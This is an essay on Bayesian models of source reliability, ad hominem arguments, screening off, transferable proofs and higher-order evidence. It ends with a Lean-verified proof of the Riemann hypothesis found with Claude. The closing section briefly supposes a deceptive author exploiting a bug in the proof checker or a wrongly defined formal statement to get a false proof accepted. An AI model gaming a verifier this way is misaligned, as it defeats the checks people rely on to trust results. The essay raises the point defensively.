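If the source is a marine biologist whom the reader thinks 90% likely to be reliable, the probability that the biologist affirms the claim is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86 if the claim is true, and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.14 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 6.1, and the reader's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.86. If the same words come from an anonymous poster whom the reader thinks 20% likely to be reliable, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, and the credence rises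 only to 0.58.

This difference carries over to the whole argument. With the other two premises of the shrimp essay still at 0.8 and 0.9, the credence that the argument is sound is 0.62 if the biologist vouches for the first premise and 0.42 if the anonymous poster does. The model also fits the earlier example in which an author's confident assertion raised a reader's credence from 0.4 to 0.5, if the reader thought the author 25% likely to be reliable.

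### A ceiling on what a doubtful source can establish

Very strong evidence can make up for a doubtful source, but only up to a point. The table shows the reader's credence for several values of P(Rel), starting from 0.5 in each case. The last column assumes that a reliable source affirms the claim whenever it is true and never when it is false.

| P(Rel) | Likelihood ratio | Credence | Credence if a reliable source is perfect |
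|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When P(Rel) is 0.6, even perfect evidence leaves the reader only 0.8 confident in the claim. Suppose there are 100 claims, half of them true, and reliable sources assess 60% of each half. Of the 50 true claims, the reliable sources affirm all 30 of theirs and the unreliable ones affirm 10 of their 20. Of the 50 false claims, the reliable sources affirm none and the unreliable ones affirm 10. So 40 of the 50 affirmed claims are true. Giving reliable sources better evidence can't remove the 10 false affirmations, because those come from unreliable sources, who would have affirmed the claims regardless of the evidence.

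This is why fifty experiments in a chain email are not much more convincing than five. Someone who makes up experiments can make up fifty as easily as five. A second source helps far more if it is independent of the first. Two independent sources, each with a P(Rel) of 0.6 and always right when reliable, would raise the reader's probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.94.

The reader can also check the evidence directly. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between a source that endorses a claim and one that passes on evidence for it, as a laboratory does when it sends a doctor a test result. An essayist writing about shrimp may do both, by saying that shrimp can suffer and by describing experiments on shelters and electric shocks. Doubts about the essayist weaken both the endorsement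 and the description, but a reader who looks up the experiments no longer depends on the description. If the reader can check every part of an argument, the writer's reliability may provide no further evidence about whether the argument is sound.

### What happens when the reader ignores the source

A reader who ignores who the author is still has to judge the author's reliability, because they must decide how much weight to give the author's statement. If they take it at face value, they treat the author as certainly reliable, and their credence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If they give it no weight, they treat the author as certainly unreliable, and their credence stays at 0.5.

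A reader who doesn't know who wrote a text should average over the people who might have written it. If the biologist and the anonymous poster are equally likely, P(Rel) is 0.55, halfway between 0.9 and 0.2, and the credence is 0.72, halfway between 0.86 and 0.58. A simple average works because a reader who starts at 0.5 expects either author to affirm the claim half the time, so the affirmation is not evidence about which of them wrote the text. If nine in ten such texts come from people like the anonymous poster, and the rest from people like the biologist, the credence is only 0.61.

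Suppose the reader learns who the author is but stays at 0.72 on principle. If the reader's estimates are right, 86 of every 100 such claims from authors like the biologist are true, and 58 of every 100 from authors like the poster. The reader expects 72 in both cases, trusting the biologist too little and the poster too much. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) make the general point that leaving out a source's reliability miscalibrates beliefs. Someone with good estimates of reliability loses accuracy by setting a name aside, though there may be good reasons to do so, such as a judge's own prejudices.

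### How people combine content and source

Experiments can test whether people weigh sources roughly as they would under the model, though not whether they should. In the model, P(Rel) multiplies the strength of the evidence, so content and source should interact. Better evidence should make more difference when it comes from a better source, at least until belief is close to certainty and has little room to rise.

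In their first experiment, Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales four short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because he has read that experiments found no side effects. The researchers varied the number of experiments (one or fifty) and where Dave had read about them (the journal *Science* or a circular email). Each student saw all four combinations, each on a different topic, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Both the better source and the stronger evidence raised the ratings, and the source had the larger effect. The two also interacted as the model implies, with especially high ratings when strong evidence came from a reliable source.

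The second experiment measured people's own beliefs. The researchers asked 120 students at Cardiff University how strongly they believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would increase their energy, before and after reading a recommendation from either an independent consumer watchdog or a spam email. The strong version of the recommendation cited scientific tests of athletes' speed and endurance, the weaker one relied on praise from sports stars, and the very weak one was about the bubbles and the name. Twenty students read each combination of source and version.

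The source mattered overall, but when the versions were taken separately, it made a significant difference only to the weaker one, not to the strong or very weak ones. For the weaker version, the watchdog changed beliefs more than the spam email did. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with the model, since a good source may add little to an already convincing message and may not be able to strengthen a very weak one much. That is possible, but groups of twenty are too small to show that the source made no difference. The researchers also had no usable measure of how strong each message seemed to the students, because the rating scale was too coarse to work out individual likelihood ratios. Without such a measure, many other results could also fit the model.

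Hahn and colleagues also examined how high belief would go. Even after the strong message from the watchdog, average belief reached only 7.6 out of 10. The model would predict this if the students didn't fully trust the watchdog, but they may also have avoided the top of the scale, as people tend to do.

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, an older theory of persuasion, predicts instead that people who think hard about a message respond mainly to its content, while people who don't are more likely to rely on cues such as who sent it. Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested the two theories by asking 260 participants how far a fictional shopper or investor should believe a recommendation. Changing the source moved their judgments more than three times as much as changing the quality of the argument, and the effect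 of each depended on the other. It made little difference whether the researchers described the character as knowledgeable and motivated. These results favour the Bayesian model, but the researchers varied how hard the character would think about the message, while the older theory is about how hard the actual recipient thinks.

### Attacks on the source

In this model, an ad hominem attack is an attempt to lower P(Rel). How much it should lower the listener's credence in the claim depends on what else the listener knows. *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) illustrates this with a listener who has no idea whether a company is a good investment and hears its owner recommend it. If the listener trusts the owner almost completely, credence that the company is a good investment rises from 0.5 to 0.995. If the listener then learns that the owner is a sociopath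 and lowers P(Rel) to 0.5, that credence drops to 0.75.

Oaksford and Hahn compare this with a doctor who smokes and advises a patient to quit. The patient already thinks it 0.8 probable that quitting would be good for her, and the doctor's advice raises this to 0.999. If she then learns that the doctor smokes, and P(Rel) drops to 0.5 as before, the probability falls only to 0.92. The same fall in trust lowers the probability of the investment claim by about 0.25 and that of the medical claim by less than 0.08. This is one reason why pointing out that a father smokes does little to discredit his warning.

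Oaksford and Hahn then gave 32 psychology students 16 dialogues to judge. In one set, a listener has heard a man argue that Ford cars drive better, and a friend objects that the man "doesn't know the first thing about cars". In others, the friend objects that a recommended contractor is owned by the speaker's father-in-law, or that the speaker criticizes other people's statistics when the speaker's own are poor. For comparison, the friend in the last set points out that a researcher who vouched for her own integrity had twice tampered with her results. The students rated how strongly the listener had believed the claim before the friend's objection and how strongly the listener should believe it afterward. The average rating fell from 0.50 to 0.37.

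The kind of attack made no overall difference, and the textbook fallacies did about as much damage as the comparison case. This poses a problem for the pragma-dialectical theory of argument, which treats fallacies as breaches of the rules of a fair discussion. Frans van Eemeren and colleagues, who work in that tradition, had found that people rate the fallacious attacks as less reasonable than a comparison case that breaks no rule. But Oaksford and Hahn asked about conviction instead of reasonableness, and a listener may think an attack unfair and still learn from it. Each kind of attack also appeared in only one storyline, so the result may not hold for others.

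Oaksford and Hahn report that their model accounts for 96% of the variation in the average ratings. This was an easier test than it sounds, because they chose four starting credences by hand to fit eight averages, so only about half of the data could have counted against the model. The model still did well. When the first person strongly believed at the start a claim that the speaker had argued for, the average rating fell from 0.71 to 0.52, and the model gives 0.53 if P(Rel) falls from 0.99 to 0.5. In every condition, belief after the attack stayed above the fitted starting credence, as we should expect if the attacks removed support for a claim without being evidence that it was false.

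Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) followed this up in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*. They found that people were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant to the truth of the claim, which they say the rules-based theory can't explain. They also think jurors are very unlikely to be able to suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to disregard a witness's bad character, but this is an extrapolation from an experiment on everyday arguments.

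A related study, *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), raises doubts about how well people judge the size of the effect. Accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest or past misconduct damaged belief in a claim as much as attacking the research behind it. Adding a charge of misconduct to news that the research was critically flawed did no further damage, which makes sense because the scientist's record can't weaken a study that has already lost its value. But a conflict of interest should usually do less damage than a critical flaw, because many scientists with something to gain do sound work.

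### What a statement reveals about its speaker

In the model, a source's reliability affects how far a reader should believe a statement, and the statement affects how reliable the reader should think the source is. If someone announces that the Earth is flat, the reader should become very slightly more confident that it is flat and much less confident that the speaker is reliable.

Suppose a sceptical reader gives a credence of 0.1 to the claim that farmed shrimp can suffer, and a sympathetic reader gives it 0.9. Both think an author is 60% likely to be reliable, with the same 0.9 and 0.1 figures as before for a reliable source. When the author affirms the claim, the sceptic's credence rises to 0.24, but trust in the author falls from 0.6 to 0.35. The sympathiser's credence rises to 0.96, and trust in the author rises to 0.71. A reader who starts at 0.5 learns nothing about the author's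 reliability from the statement.

Collins and colleagues (2018) tested whether a speaker changes belief in a claim and whether the claim changes trust in the speaker. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing various claims were, then rated them again after imagining a particular person making them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliable speakers raised belief by about 1.8 points and unreliable speakers lowered it by about 0.7. Another 131 people rated the speakers, and their trust in a speaker rose by about half a point after an expected claim and fell by about 1.1 points after an unexpected one.

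When the researchers repeated both experiments with online workers, 79 in each, they confirmed most of these results, but the loss of trust after unexpected claims was only about 0.2 points, too uncertain to distinguish from no change. In a final experiment with 416 people, the speaker made an expected or an unexpected remark and later a different, neutral claim. People found the neutral claim about 0.6 points more convincing after an expected remark than after an unexpected one, although nobody had asked them to think about the speaker's reliability.

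Bovens and Hartmann's model can't explain why unreliable speakers lowered belief, because in their model the worst a source can do is give no information. A model by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allows for anti-reliable sources, whose claims are evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues think their results fit that model better.

But some of the speakers in the study are poor examples of anti-reliability. The 2015 paper includes a five-year-old with a toy weather station who reports the highest June temperature in Stockholm. The child may be hopeless at measuring temperature, but nothing suggests that the child is more likely to name a figure when it is wrong than when it is right. A simpler explanation is that people partly believed the bare claim at first because they assumed it came from an ordinary source, and believed it less when they learned who the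 speaker was. Their initial belief would have been an average over unknown sources, and it would have fallen without anyone taking the child's word as evidence against the temperature.

If a source loses a reader's trust by saying something surprising, corroboration can restore it. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and its source a probability of 0.6 of being reliable, and reliable sources are always right. After the source affirms the claim, the reader's trust in the source falls to 0.47. If a second, independent source of the same kind agrees, trust in the first rises to 0.65, and agreement from a third raises it to 0.72. Madsen and colleagues found this fall and recovery in people's judgments. They also found that trust fell again when people learned that the sources had a shared background, such as having all attended the same poor school, which makes their agreement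 weaker evidence.

### When the estimate of reliability is a guess

The model's inputs, including P(Rel), are guesses, and a critic might object that this makes a credence of 0.86 a guess too. But a reader who refuses to estimate reliability ends up with an extreme estimate by default, as we have seen. A rough estimate is also often good enough. In the shrimp example, any P(Rel) between 0.4 and 0.7 leads to a credence between 0.66 and 0.78.

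The criticism is more serious when there are many sources, because the errors multiply. Suppose three independent authors say shrimp can suffer, and the reader gives each a P(Rel) of 0.9 when 0.2 would have been right. The reader ends up with a probability of 0.996 that shrimp can suffer, instead of 0.72. Treating authors as independent when they all copied from one another has a similar effect.

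In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) studied this problem by simulating agents who reason perfectly except that they may misjudge the quality of their evidence. They compared two ways of improving an agent's estimate of a source's reliability. The agent can wait to see whether the source's claims turn out to be true, or judge the source by how well its claims fit what the agent already expects. Under some conditions, agents reach accurate beliefs despite misjudging their evidence, and under others no strategy helps. So the critic is right that the model can't guarantee accuracy, since it shows how to use an estimate of reliability but not where to get a good one.

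### Judging sources by whether they agree with us

Where the estimates come from matters even more if readers judge sources by their own opinions. The sceptic and the sympathiser heard the same author make the same statement, but the sceptic now gives that author a 0.35 probability of being reliable and the sympathiser gives 0.71. If the author next makes a claim on an unrelated question, and both readers start at 0.5, their disagreement about shrimp will lead them to disagree about the new claim too, with the sceptic moving to 0.64 and the sympathiser to 0.78.

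Anti-reliability makes this much worse. Suppose both readers think the author is either reliable or a systematic misleader, who affirms claims 10% of the time when they are true and 90% of the time when they are false. Both again start with 60% trust. After they have heard the author on shrimp, the sympathiser's confidence in the unrelated claim rises from 0.5 to 0.80 when the author makes it, while the sceptic's falls from 0.5 to 0.30. Collins and colleagues note that simulated societies built on Olsson and Angere's model typically polarise, and suggest that something similar may happen in politics.

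Readers can polarise even when they start with no view on the question. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that different initial opinions about the sources are enough. For example, two readers both start at 0.5 on whether shrimp can suffer, then hear a campaign group affirm it and a trade body deny it. One gives the campaign group a P(Rel) of 0.9 and the trade body 0.2, and the other reverses the figures. The first ends up at 0.82 and the second at 0.18, although both have followed Bayes' theorem exactly.

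Some of this damage comes from applying the model badly. The sceptic should move from 0.1 to 0.24 when the author affirms that shrimp can suffer. That calculation already allows for the possibility that such a surprising statement comes from an unreliable author. A sceptic who first cuts trust to 0.35 because of the statement, and then uses the lower figure to decide how much weight to give the statement, will move only to 0.17. This counts the same disagreement twice, an easy mistake because it can feel like careful reasoning.

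Avoiding double counting doesn't help a reader whose starting opinions are badly wrong, because that reader will distrust the people who could correct those opinions. In the simulations published as *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, judging sources by how well their claims fit prior expectations fails systematically under unfavourable conditions. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn describe some recent results for Olsson's model as "disastrous". But readers can't simply stop judging sources this way, because a statement that conflicts with everything they know is a sign that something is wrong with its source. A reader who ignored that sign would keep trusting someone who believes the Earth is flat.

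A better remedy is to base trust on statements that the reader can check. In *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, Hu and Ho use a model to argue that a listener can rationally infer a source's credibility only by relying on some knowledge that the listener and source share. The reader of the shrimp essay can check whether it describes the research correctly, even though they can't check whether shrimp suffer. If the author writes that reviewers found strong evidence of sentience in the main farmed species, the author has misreported them, and the sceptic and the sympathiser should both trust the author less.

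## When a checked argument makes its author irrelevant

A reader who has checked a claim no longer needs the author's word for it, so enough checking should make the author irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, explained this in the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), using an example with a listener called Arthur and four speakers.

Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, make equally surprising claims about rocks without giving arguments. Arthur gives Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie argue for claims about physics. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie makes several leaps of faith, and both say this is the best explanation they can give. Arthur gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

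Authority and argument have so far seemed to count equally as evidence, but a difference appears if Arthur asks each speaker for what was missing. Suppose Barry and Charles produce equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, whether both are physicists or both are clowns. If Arthur can follow the arguments, David's claim is still far more plausible than Ernie's, but Barry has at most a slight advantage over Charles. Authority adds little once someone fully knows the arguments, though knowing the authorities doesn't remove the need to hear the arguments.

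### Screening off

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. One piece of evidence screens off another if knowing the first makes the second irrelevant, as the running sprinkler does with the night.

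Truth, argument and expert belief form a similar chain:

truth → argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts come to believe the claims because they have met those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists, and so a sign of truth. A reader who already has the argument gets nothing further from the sign:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

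In other words, the expert's belief has a likelihood ratio of 1 given the argument, like a second test on the same blood sample.

The equation holds only if the expert's belief has no connection to the truth except through the argument. The reader must have the whole argument, including everything that convinced the expert, and be able to follow it, since otherwise the technical steps are uninformative. The expert must also not know of any counterevidence that the reader lacks. If the expert has searched for objections and found none, the expert's belief reflects that search as well as the argument, and the reader can still learn from it.

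Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence, and that a reader can't remove this advantage just by hearing the evidence they considered. Judging the strength of a step in an argument may also take intuition that a reader would need thirty years of experience to match. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on it, than to the same statement from Yudkowsky. But the advantage is small, and a better argument easily outweighs it. When Yudkowsky found a mistake in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra settled the matter.

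The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the essay that the conditions rarely hold. Only a few technical fields have audiences who could understand a full technical case, and even there people seldom present one. Their arguments often include only a small fraction of what convinced them. This seriously limits how often screening off happens, though it doesn't affect the equation. It also suggests applying the equation to parts of an argument, such as the logic of the shrimp essay.

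### When the reader might miss a mistake

Even a reader who has the whole argument may overlook a flaw. Suppose that 95% of an expert's arguments and 50% of a novice's are valid. A valid argument always passes the reader's check, while an invalid one passes only if the reader misses the flaw. The table shows how confident the reader should be that an argument that passes is valid.

| Chance of missing a flaw | Credence if the expert wrote it | Credence if the novice wrote it |
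|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.9995 | 0.99 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

A reader who misses every flaw learns nothing by checking and has only the author's record to go on. If the reader misses 20% of flaws, the author still makes a noticeable difference. If the reader misses 1%, it hardly matters who wrote the argument. The odds of validity are still 19 times higher for the expert, as they were before the check, but both credences are so close to 1 that the difference has little effect. The author becomes completely irrelevant only if the check is infallible.

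These figures hold only if the reader is equally likely to miss flaws in the expert's argument and in the novice's. A skilled author's mistakes may be harder to spot, especially if the author is trying to hide them.

### Proofs that need no trust

Mathematicians come closest to meeting Yudkowsky's conditions. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert would come to believe its conclusion just by considering its steps. The reader needs the right training and must accept the premises, but doesn't need to trust the author.

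The blog post *Deductive proofs* traces this ideal to public debates in ancient Greece, in which one speaker tried to establish a conclusion and an opponent tried to block it. A proof still has to withstand a reader who plays the opponent. When Edward Nelson announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent, other mathematicians immediately examined it. Terence Tao found a flaw, and Nelson withdrew the claim. In a comment on the post, Easwaran adds that mathematicians learn a great deal from testimony. Transferability ensures that no accepted result has to depend on testimony.

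The Miller–Rabin test shows what can go wrong without transferability. It is a fast way to check whether a large odd number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. The tester picks a smaller number at random and uses it in a short calculation. A prime passes whichever number the tester picks, while a composite number, which has other divisors, passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks.

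To test whether 25 is prime, the tester subtracts 1 and halves the result until it is odd, which takes three halvings and gives 3. The check with 7 starts by raising 7 to the power of 3 and dividing by 25, which leaves a remainder of 18. Squaring 18 and dividing by 25 again leaves 24, which is one less than 25, so 25 passes even though it is composite. With 2 in place of 7, the three remainders are 8, 14 and 21. To pass, 25 would need a first remainder of 1 or a remainder of 24 among the three, so it fails and can't be prime. Of the numbers from 2 to 23, only 7 and 18 let it pass.

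If a tester picks ten checks at random, a composite number has at most a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance of passing them all. A prime always passes, so ten passes give a likelihood ratio of at least 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, in favour of the number being prime. The probability that it is prime also depends on the prior odds. If the tester started with a 1% credence that it was prime, the ten passes raise the odds to at least 10,000 to 1.

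Suppose the tester publishes the ten checks with all the calculations. A reader can confirm the arithmetic, but not that the tester chose the checks at random. A dishonest tester with a composite number could keep running checks and publish only the passes. Some composites pass about a quarter of all checks, so finding ten passes would take about forty tries. If the tester would do this, the reader would probably see ten passes whether the number was prime or composite. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the passes are almost no evidence that the number is prime.

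The same page of correct calculations can be overwhelming evidence from an honest author and nearly worthless from a dishonest one. Its strength as evidence depends on how the author chose the checks, which a reader can't see. The same problem arises outside mathematics whenever an author picks which evidence to present.

Easwaran points out that fixing the list of checks in advance does not solve the problem if the author is free to choose the number, because the author can look for a composite that passes those checks.

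In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) proposes a simpler remedy, that readers can run their own random checks. Jackson argues that readers always do some of the work themselves. For example, a published proof may state without explanation that 3/10 is less than 4/13, and one reader will confirm this by cross-multiplying, another by comparing decimals. Similarly, an author can suggest the Miller–Rabin test and leave the reader to carry it out. The author's own random numbers are a historical detail and not part of the mathematics.

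Jackson is right that a reader who runs new checks doesn't have to trust the author. But the conclusion is then credible because of those new checks, and the ten on the page are no more convincing than before. Whether the reader has run the new checks matters more than whether we call the argument transferable.

Most scientific evidence is like the author's ten checks. Easwaran notes that readers must take a scientist's word that an experiment happened as described, although other scientists can often repeat it. The same is true of the shelter experiments behind the shrimp essay. Philosophical arguments, by contrast, can be transferable. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described cases where someone seems to have a justified true belief without having knowledge. A reader who agrees about the cases has a reason to reject the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, whoever Gettier was. Moral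 premises, including the shrimp essay's principle, are harder to check in this way than they seem.

### Proofs with mistakes in them

Published proofs are often imperfect. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro describes how mathematicians accept proofs that contain serious mistakes, as long as experts can repair them without developing significant new mathematics. For example, mathematicians who worked through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but they could correct these with Perelman's own methods. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, who wrote out the proof in detail, gave full credit for proving the conjecture to Perelman and Richard Hamilton, whose earlier work laid much of the groundwork.

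A proof like this is usually not transferable as written, because a typical expert would have to notice the mistakes and work out how to repair them. D'Alessandro therefore rejects transferability as a requirement for acceptable proofs and proposes that they need only be "corrigible", meaning correct in outline and repairable by the mathematical community. Journal referees seem to apply a similar standard. The seven mathematicians Line Andersen interviewed about refereeing said they checked whether each result seemed reasonable and then went line by line only through the parts that looked surprising or suspicious.

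The author's identity can still matter when a referee has skipped a step, because the author's record bears on whether the step is right, or at least repairable. Checking the step would remove the need for that evidence, but the referee often judges that the time is better spent elsewhere. D'Alessandro thinks this is sensible. Journals already take a long time to review papers, and the proofs that matter most will get further scrutiny when other mathematicians use them.

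### How anyone can be uncertain about logic

The table above gives a reader credences of less than 1 in arguments that may well be valid. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow this. If a conclusion follows from some premises, a rational person must be at least as confident in the conclusion as in the premises taken together. For example, whether a number is prime follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms should already be certain of the answer, however long the number is. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because the theory seems to require people to know every consequence of what they believe.

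The problem also affects the likelihood ratio. To work out how strongly ten passes support the claim that a number is prime, we need the probability of ten passes if it is composite. But if the number is prime, the standard theory assigns probability 0 to its being composite, so any probability conditional on its being composite is undefined.

Easwaran describes two ways to relax the theory, though neither is a complete solution. Daniel Garber proposed treating the relevant statements as simple units with no internal structure, so that a person can be unsure about the logical connections between them and learn them. This still requires certainty about very long combinations of the units. Haim Gaifman proposed assigning probabilities only to a limited set of statements, such as those short enough for the person to grasp, and requiring consistency only for reasoning that stays within that set.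 This may still require certainty about a proof with far too many lines, if each line is easy.

We need to allow for rational uncertainty about logic. A mathematician can rationally be unsure whether a 100-digit number is prime, and someone who already knew every consequence of the axioms would have no use for proofs. Once we allow this uncertainty, another person's opinion can be evidence about a logical question, as can anything that suggests we have reasoned badly.

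### Evidence that one has checked badly

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's own thinking on a subject is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that at her altitude she may be short of oxygen, which impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. Pilots in this condition get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel she has, but it seems reckless for her to set out over the Pacific.

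Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives a similar case about pure logic. A participant in an experiment learns that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that they drugged the participant's coffee. The drug affects 80% of people, who feel normal but almost always get such puzzles wrong. Only about one in five people who take it can be expected to answer correctly, so the participant should become much less confident, even if the drug had no effect and the reasoning was perfect.

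Christensen thinks the participant has to "bracket" the original reasoning, or set it aside at least to some extent. Otherwise, the participant could argue that the answer is obviously right, so the drug can't have worked. But the experimenters have videos of people on the drug who are just as sure of absurd answers. The reasoning still proves the conclusion, and a friend who hasn't taken the drug can rely on it fully, but the participant can't and would do better to ask the friend.

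A reader in the participant's position has moved up the table of credences, towards the row where checking provides no evidence. The more likely a reader is to miss a flaw, the more the author's record matters. Checking an argument may therefore make its author irrelevant for a rested reader, but not for the same reader after a night without sleep.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly agrees that evidence about one's reliability counts. Kelly imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. The mathematician then shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently says it is unsound. They are all wrong, but Kelly thinks the mathematician would be unreasonable to remain almost certain.

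Kelly and Christensen differ over how much weight the proof keeps. Kelly argues against the Equal Weight View, on which people who are equally good at judging a question should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. Christensen is sympathetic to this view. Kelly objects that it lets opinions outweigh the evidence they were based on. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.3 in some hypothesis. Both misread it, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. The Equal Weight View implies that if they split the difference, 0.8 becomes the reasonable credence for them. Kelly denies that comparing opinions can make their mistake reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen answers that they have responded correctly to part of their evidence but are still less rational than someone who also read the rest of it correctly.

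This answer removes much of the worry behind the objection by accepting that the original evidence still affects how rational the two people are. It doesn't help them, though, because neither can tell that they have misread the evidence. They could find out by going back to it or by asking someone who hadn't made the same mistake. When people dispute an argument, finding the step they disagree on is usually more useful to a reader than averaging their verdicts.

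### Whether a judgment replaces the evidence behind it

According to Yudkowsky, an argument screens off an expert's opinion of it. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, examines the reverse principle, that people's judgments screen off the evidence they based them on. Someone who has studied the evidence and reached a verdict would then have only the verdict to go on. Weatherson thinks this principle is false, and that Christensen's treatment of the drug case and the Equal Weight View both need it. The table rests on a similar assumption, because it uses only the author's record and the fact that the argument passed the reader's check.

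In one of Weatherson's counterexamples, a doctor named Helen has been on duty for 12 hours. Doctors at that stage are typically too cautious. Helen isn't, but she has no reason to think she is an exception. She judges that a patient probably needs a certain drug and that further tests would rule out any risk of harm. If her judgment were all she had to go on, she should correct it for excessive caution and prescribe the drug at once. Weatherson says this would be terrible medical practice.

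It would be, but the example doesn't refute the principle. Helen could become slightly more confident in the drug and still order the tests, because a mistake could seriously harm the patient. How sure she should be and how sure she needs to be before acting are separate questions.

Weatherson's other argument is stronger. If a judgment replaces the evidence behind it, then a second judgment based on the first should replace the first, and so on without end. Weatherson illustrates this with a baseball fan who is slightly overconfident and knows it. The fan's credence that the home team will win is 0.70, and correcting for the bias lowers it to about 0.68. If the fan treats 0.68 as a new judgment with the same bias, the next correction gives about 0.66. Repeated corrections bring the credence down to 0.5, even though the fan knows that the home team is much stronger.

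The fan's mistake is to apply the correction more than once. If the record of overconfidence comes from the fan's first judgments, it isn't evidence about judgments the fan has already corrected. Weatherson sees no good reason to stop after the first correction, but this seems to be one. If people also had a record of how well their corrected judgments turned out, they should use that too, and stop correcting when they run out of such evidence.

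Weatherson's argument still shows that a judgment can't simply replace the evidence. A reader who remembers only that an argument passed a check has less evidence than one who still has the argument and can check it again. Christensen asks people to set their reasoning aside only to some extent, so they don't have to treat it as if they no longer had it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on a single line. Most mathematicians already believed it because no one had found a counterexample and it explained so much.

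Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, and Alpöge's reputation couldn't make up for that. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

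But the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By contrast, when Thomas Hales submitted a partly computerised proof of the Kepler conjecture to the *Annals of Mathematics*, referees spent several years on it, and the journal accepted only the part that didn't depend on a computer.

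Easwaran called computer proofs borderline cases of transferability. Readers can examine any part of the reasoning and run the program themselves, but they rely on a machine to go through the whole. Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis because of this proof haven't run the check themselves and rely on testimony about it from people who have. Lean applies the same rules to a file whether it comes from a Fields medallist, an AI system or a known fraud, so once the file has passed, learning who wrote it should make almost no difference.

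Readers now have to trust the checker instead of the author. A bug in Lean could let a false step through, and a deceptive author might look for one. Independent checks make this much less likely, because the same false step would have to get past all of them. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the result with further computer checks, which also covered a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

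Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If a file wrongly defined the zeta function so that it never equalled zero, it would be trivial to prove that all its zeros lie on the required line. Lean, or any other program that checks the steps, would accept the proof because every step would be correct. But the statement and the definitions it depends on are far shorter than the proof, so specialists can read them without following any of the proof's 17 million lines.

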